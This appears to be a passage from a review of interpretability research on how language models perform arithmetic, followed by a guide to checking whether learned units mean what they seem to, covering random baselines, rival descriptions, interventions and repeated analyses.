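Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same kinds of neurons in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They posed each calculation as a bare sum, as a word problem and as Python code, and found that all three formats shared a core of influential neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction.

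Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that failures come from how the input activates it. The shared neurons support the first claim. The corrections are weaker evidence for the second, because the copied neurons are in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer. Copying them may simply have supplied the finished answer.

### Rules and waves in the same neurons

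Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so the choice of models alone cannot explain why their descriptions differ. But Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to a neuron's input, while Nikankin and colleagues assigned rules according to when its output was high.

A neuron with a periodic input can appear to follow an arithmetic rule. Suppose the input is a cosine of a + b that peaks at 95, and the neuron is active only when the cosine exceeds 0.9. A neuron with a period of 10 responds to sums that end in 5, and one with a period of 100 responds to sums from 88 to 102. Within that range, only 95 activates both neurons. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would label the first as a remainder rule and the second as a range rule.

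Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports much the same combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum along one path and determines its last digit along another. The last-digit path resembles a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, so its own explanation does not help in choosing between descriptions of how it adds.

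Anthropic's units are features, which a separate tool extracts from a model's activations, so they may not correspond to individual neurons. This difference may matter less than it seems, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explained Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a grammar task about as compactly with neurons as with features.

The wave and range descriptions predict different results for larger numbers. A wave with period 100 that favours 14 also favours 114, but a rule for sums between 10 and 20 does not. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations for 14, the probability of 114 often rose too, and such answers were sometimes more probable than the expected one. This supports the wave description, at least for layer 18 of the model they studied. However, some of Claude's units respond to sums that begin with particular digits,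 and a combination of only a few waves cannot describe those units.

Researchers still disagree about whether any part of the model represents the whole sum. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the model represents a + b as a helix that later layers use, but a collection of independent rules could support the right answer without one. The transfer of sums between months and plain addition supports the view that Llama 3.1 8B represents the whole sum. Its later layers could still use many separate rules to turn the sum into an answer, so both accounts may be right about different layers.

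The detailed evidence comes from fairly old models. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia and Mistral 7B from 2023, and the Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Fu and colleagues' results include newer and much larger models but concern how embeddings represent numbers, not how the models add. The experiments also test answers given without written working, mostly for numbers that fit into a single token. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Mistral 7B reads numbers that way, and Levy and Geva found the same digit circles in it, but they tested the effect of editing the circles only in Llama.

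## How to check that a learned unit means what it seems to mean

Researchers have described neurons in GPT-J both as waves and as simple rules, and both descriptions fit, so a good fit is not enough to show what a unit means. Each of the seven checks below catches a different mistake. The easiest come first and need only a calculation or a recording of activations. The later ones require changing the network or training more networks.

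### State the claim

A vague claim, such as "this neuron has something to do with position on the dial", is hard to disprove because it rules out almost nothing. A more specific claim is "for every pair of inputs, this neuron's activity follows a wave of frequency 42, and the network does worse without it". Either half of that claim could be false, so each needs its own test. It also helps to define terms more narrowly than McCracken and colleagues defined approximate cosets.

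Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four claims about an attention head that researchers often treat as one:

1. The model does worse at a task without the head.
2. A simple readout can recover information about the task from the head's activation.
3. After an experimenter removes the head, restoring its activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
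4. Copying its activation into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original prompt's computation there.

Quirke tested heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Eight of the heads or groups of heads given as examples met the first three conditions, and all eight failed the fourth. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, so the result shows that a unit can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, but not how often this happens.

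### Compute a baseline

Even random weights look slightly periodic, because one of the 56 frequencies always comes out strongest. Suppose a neuron has 113 input weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The coefficients A and B are then independent and have the same spread at every frequency, so no frequency has an advantage. The powers A² + B² follow an exponential distribution. Dividing each by their total gives 56 shares that behave like the pieces of a stick broken at 55 random points. The average piece is 1/56 of the stick, or 1.8 per cent, but the longest piece is on average:

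$$\frac{1}{56}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{56}\right)=\frac{4.61}{56}\approx 8.2\%$$

The sum comes from ordering the powers from smallest to largest. On average, the smallest is 1/56 of the mean power, the next is larger by 1/55 of the mean, and so on, until the largest exceeds the second largest by the full mean. A neuron with 8 per cent of its power at its strongest frequency is therefore about what we would expect from chance.

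The baseline is higher for a neuron chosen as the clearest in its layer. Each piece of the stick is longer than x with probability (1 − x)⁵⁵. The piece at one end, for example, is longer than x only if all 55 breaks fall beyond x. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 × 56 = 28,672 pieces, so the expected number longer than x is 28,672 × (1 − x)⁵⁵, which equals 1 when x is about 17 per cent. The most periodic of 512 random neurons will therefore have about 17 per cent of its power at one frequency (the average is slightly higher, near 18).

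These figures assume independent numbers, and smoothing breaks that assumption. If we replace each random weight with the average of itself and its five neighbours on each side, the high frequencies mostly disappear, and the strongest remaining frequency holds roughly a third of the power on average.

Averaging a neuron's activity over all input pairs with the same sum has a less obvious effect. For a squaring neuron with random weights u and v, the average for the sum s is a constant plus

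$$\frac{2}{113}\sum_a u(a)\,v(s-a)$$

This is a convolution, so its power at each frequency is proportional to the power of u times the power of v. Products of random numbers vary more than the numbers themselves, so the strongest frequency now holds about 16 per cent of the power on average, or about 20 per cent if both inputs share the same weights.

Smithline and Mascioli averaged activity in this way, so 8 per cent may be too low a baseline for their gated neurons, whose average concentration was 17 per cent. One of their dense networks scored only 9 per cent, though, so the effect may be smaller in a transformer. The safest baseline is the same measurement on untrained copies of the network.

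Researchers have also used untrained copies to find weaknesses in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding units in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction, and researchers hope these directions are the units the original network uses.

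Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, and they then tested how well the description picked out the words that activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models.

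Random networks can score well because every occurrence of a word such as "Tuesday" starts with the same activations. A feature can therefore respond to that one word, which makes it easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance. They also measured how many different words activate each feature, and found that this number grew in later layers only in trained models. So although the descriptions were accurate for both trained and random networks, a high score did not show that the model had learned anything.

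Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made parts of the autoencoder random. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

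The closest matches came mostly from a version whose feature directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This restriction is loose, because a direction at that limit can have an overlap of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the fact-editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. In another design, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Their results are good evidence that the usual scores are insensitive, but weaker evidence that training the directions achieves little.

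A baseline can also be too easy to beat, as random routing was for expert routers.

### Test rival descriptions

Even a description that beats every baseline may be one of many that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could count the alternatives. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

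In one study, researchers first searched a network for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could be carrying them out. Both algorithms passed an intervention test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

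No network had only one reading, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to match only four outputs. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Modular addition has thousands of input pairs, which should rule out many more explanations. But a larger task doesn't guarantee a unique one. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

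Researchers can check what a unit means by finding a case where two descriptions of it make different predictions, as waves and range rules did for larger numbers in language models. A test is less useful if networks of another kind also pass it, as happened with Stander and colleagues' interventions. Some tasks prevent a test, for example when an operation always occurs at the same position.

One option is to accept several valid descriptions of the same network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and that an explanation may only need to be useful for prediction and control. Accepting several descriptions works well when they are compatible, like the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks. It is less satisfying when a neuron is an AND gate in one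 description and an OR gate in another. Either description may be good enough to predict the network's ordinary answers, but the two may give different predictions for what happens when someone changes that neuron.

### Try another basis

Some patterns depend on the axes a researcher chooses. If two neurons are pure waves of equal height with frequencies 5 and 12, their sum and difference contain the same information as the original pair, but the sum and difference each have a Fourier concentration of only 0.5. A layer can therefore have a simple structure even when its individual neurons look disorderly, as in Smithline and Mascioli's gated networks. Regrouping the neurons by frequency also revealed nearly the same disc in the Clock and Pizza networks.

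There is some reason to treat the neurons in a feedforward block as the natural axes, because the activation function acts on each of them separately. That reason doesn't apply to the entries of an embedding, so researchers often search for better axes. With enough freedom, however, they can find axes that fit almost any interpretation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied how much freedom is too much. They examined a common way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm:

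1. Choose an intermediate result in the algorithm, such as whether two inputs are equal.
2. Learn a reversible map that rewrites the network's activations as new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold that result.
3. Copy those coordinates from a run on another input, and convert everything back into activations.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

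They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof requires that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that can produce it. The map can then identify the input from its activations and put the desired intermediate result in the chosen coordinates. After the copying step, it can convert the new combination into activations that produce the required answer. An algorithm can therefore pass because the map computes the intermediate results, even if the network does not.

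In practice, such maps can succeed even on networks that cannot do the task. One of Sutter and colleagues' tasks uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna". With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for this task passed 100 per cent of the tests on Pythia models with random weights. It also matched trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though less closely. On another task, about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most flexible map passed over 80 per cent of the tests on an untrained network.

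One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the axes but not bend them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more successful during training at about the same time as the model became more accurate. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may also perform part of the computation.

Allowing only linear maps could also hide real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports that nobody had yet found a language model that computes with a variable stored in non-linear form. Linear maps therefore seem a reasonable default for language models, but they can't show whether non-linear units exist.

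Researchers can also test the map on a new kind of input. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from the maps' training data. Holding out random examples is therefore too easy a test. For a network that adds modulo 113, a researcher could train the map on sums of some numbers and test it on sums of others.

### Intervene

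A unit can pass the earlier checks even if the network doesn't use it, as with the decodable quotients in Darade and Thorat's network. An intervention can rule this out, but it also needs a control.

In Quirke's most instructive example, Qwen2.5 7B answered questions about adding and subtracting times. Removing five attention heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of questions. Restoring the most important head's activation within the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage caused by removing that head. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the head helps the model recognise or carry out the operation.

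Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. The answer to the addition question became about 3.4 times more likely, as expected if the head carries the instruction to add. But in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the corresponding figure was 3.8. The head must therefore carry something broader about the prompt than the instruction to add.

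This suggests a stricter standard, that a unit must have the same effect in a new setting. Some units meet it, such as the sums that Feucht and colleagues copied from questions about months into plain addition problems.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Quirke checked the method with a function vector, an average activation known to make a model perform a particular task. Adding the vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The heads may therefore carry an instruction too weak to override the one in the prompt.

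Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract modulo 10. Only one developed a compact signal for the operation. In that network, adding the signal for the other operation switched the answer in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. The method can therefore detect a signal strong enough to override a prompt, but Quirke has not shown that it can do so for attention heads in a large model.

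### Repeat over seeds and analysis choices

A unit found in one network may be an accident of that training run. Even finding it in five networks out of five is limited evidence that nearly all networks learn it. If 45 per cent of networks lacked the unit, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding it in all five. With 50 networks out of 50, the same 5 per cent chance would arise if about 6 per cent of networks lacked it.

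Repeating an analysis of the same network can also give different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the search dropped connections whose removal made little difference. On each model, the researchers ran the search three times for each of four groups of words, from rare to common, and three times for a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

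The models seemed at first to use somewhat different circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits found with words from the same group shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections on average, while circuits for different groups shared 36.6 per cent. The difference is small but larger than chance would explain.

The connections unique to one group of words also helped the model with all the other groups. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections shared by every group, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the group's own words and by 73 points on other words. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. The model seems to have several routes for the same computation, and small differences in the input affect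 which ones the search keeps.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Using the same method, they then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes their negative result for word frequency fairly convincing, although the method works on whole components and would miss differences between features within a component.

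*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis more widely, using GPT-2 small and the same kind of sentences about people giving things to each other. It combined different search methods, ways of removing connections, measures of success and other choices, all taken from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. The table shows how often two analyses led to different statements.

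| What the comparison holds constant | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The choice of prompts (seed) | 73.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| The same, for random circuits | 38.2% |

The two most common conclusions contradict each other, with 41 per cent of the analyses pointing to the early layers and 28 per cent to the late layers. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, so varying only that choice would have made the results look more stable than they are. The comparison with random circuits shows that the searches find something, but much less than a single published circuit might suggest.

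Mahale also disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of examples, but given their accuracies, chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This is weaker evidence against Bayat Makou and colleagues than it appears. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the least accurate circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, roughly what random guessing between the two names would give. Random guesses would not agree beyond chance either. The most accurate circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time, agreed on up to 92 per cent of examples but made their few mistakes on different examples. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared only circuits that recovered at least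 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Both results can be true, because circuits may be nearly interchangeable only when they do the task well.

Both studies repeated the analysis without retraining the models. Repeating the analysis tests whether a description of one network is reliable. A claim about what networks generally learn also requires retraining, to test whether other networks learn the same unit.

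### Measure how much behaviour is explained

A correct description of one unit may cover only a small part of what the network does, so researchers usually report how much of the network's activations or answers their explanation reproduces, although these figures can also be misleading.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative the share of variance explained is. They generated artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

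When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9 per cent. One of the others found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When many directions are crowded into one space, an autoencoder can approximately rebuild the same activations in many ways, so a good reconstruction does not show that it has found the directions that produced them.

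Accuracy can also be misleading if the test keeps more of the network than the explanation includes. Many studies of circuits keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, including those excluded during the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that keeps only the chosen connections. For the part of the circuit shared by all groups of words, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with the looser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where the explanation seemed nearly complete but left out most of what the model needed.

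A fair test removes everything the explanation leaves out and reports the loss as well as the accuracy, since a network can keep giving the right answers while assigning them much lower probability. It should also remove the proposed units and keep the rest, as Nanda and colleagues did, to see whether the network can produce the answer another way. For small networks, a proven lower bound on accuracy, like the one Wu and colleagues calculated for permutations, is an even stricter test.
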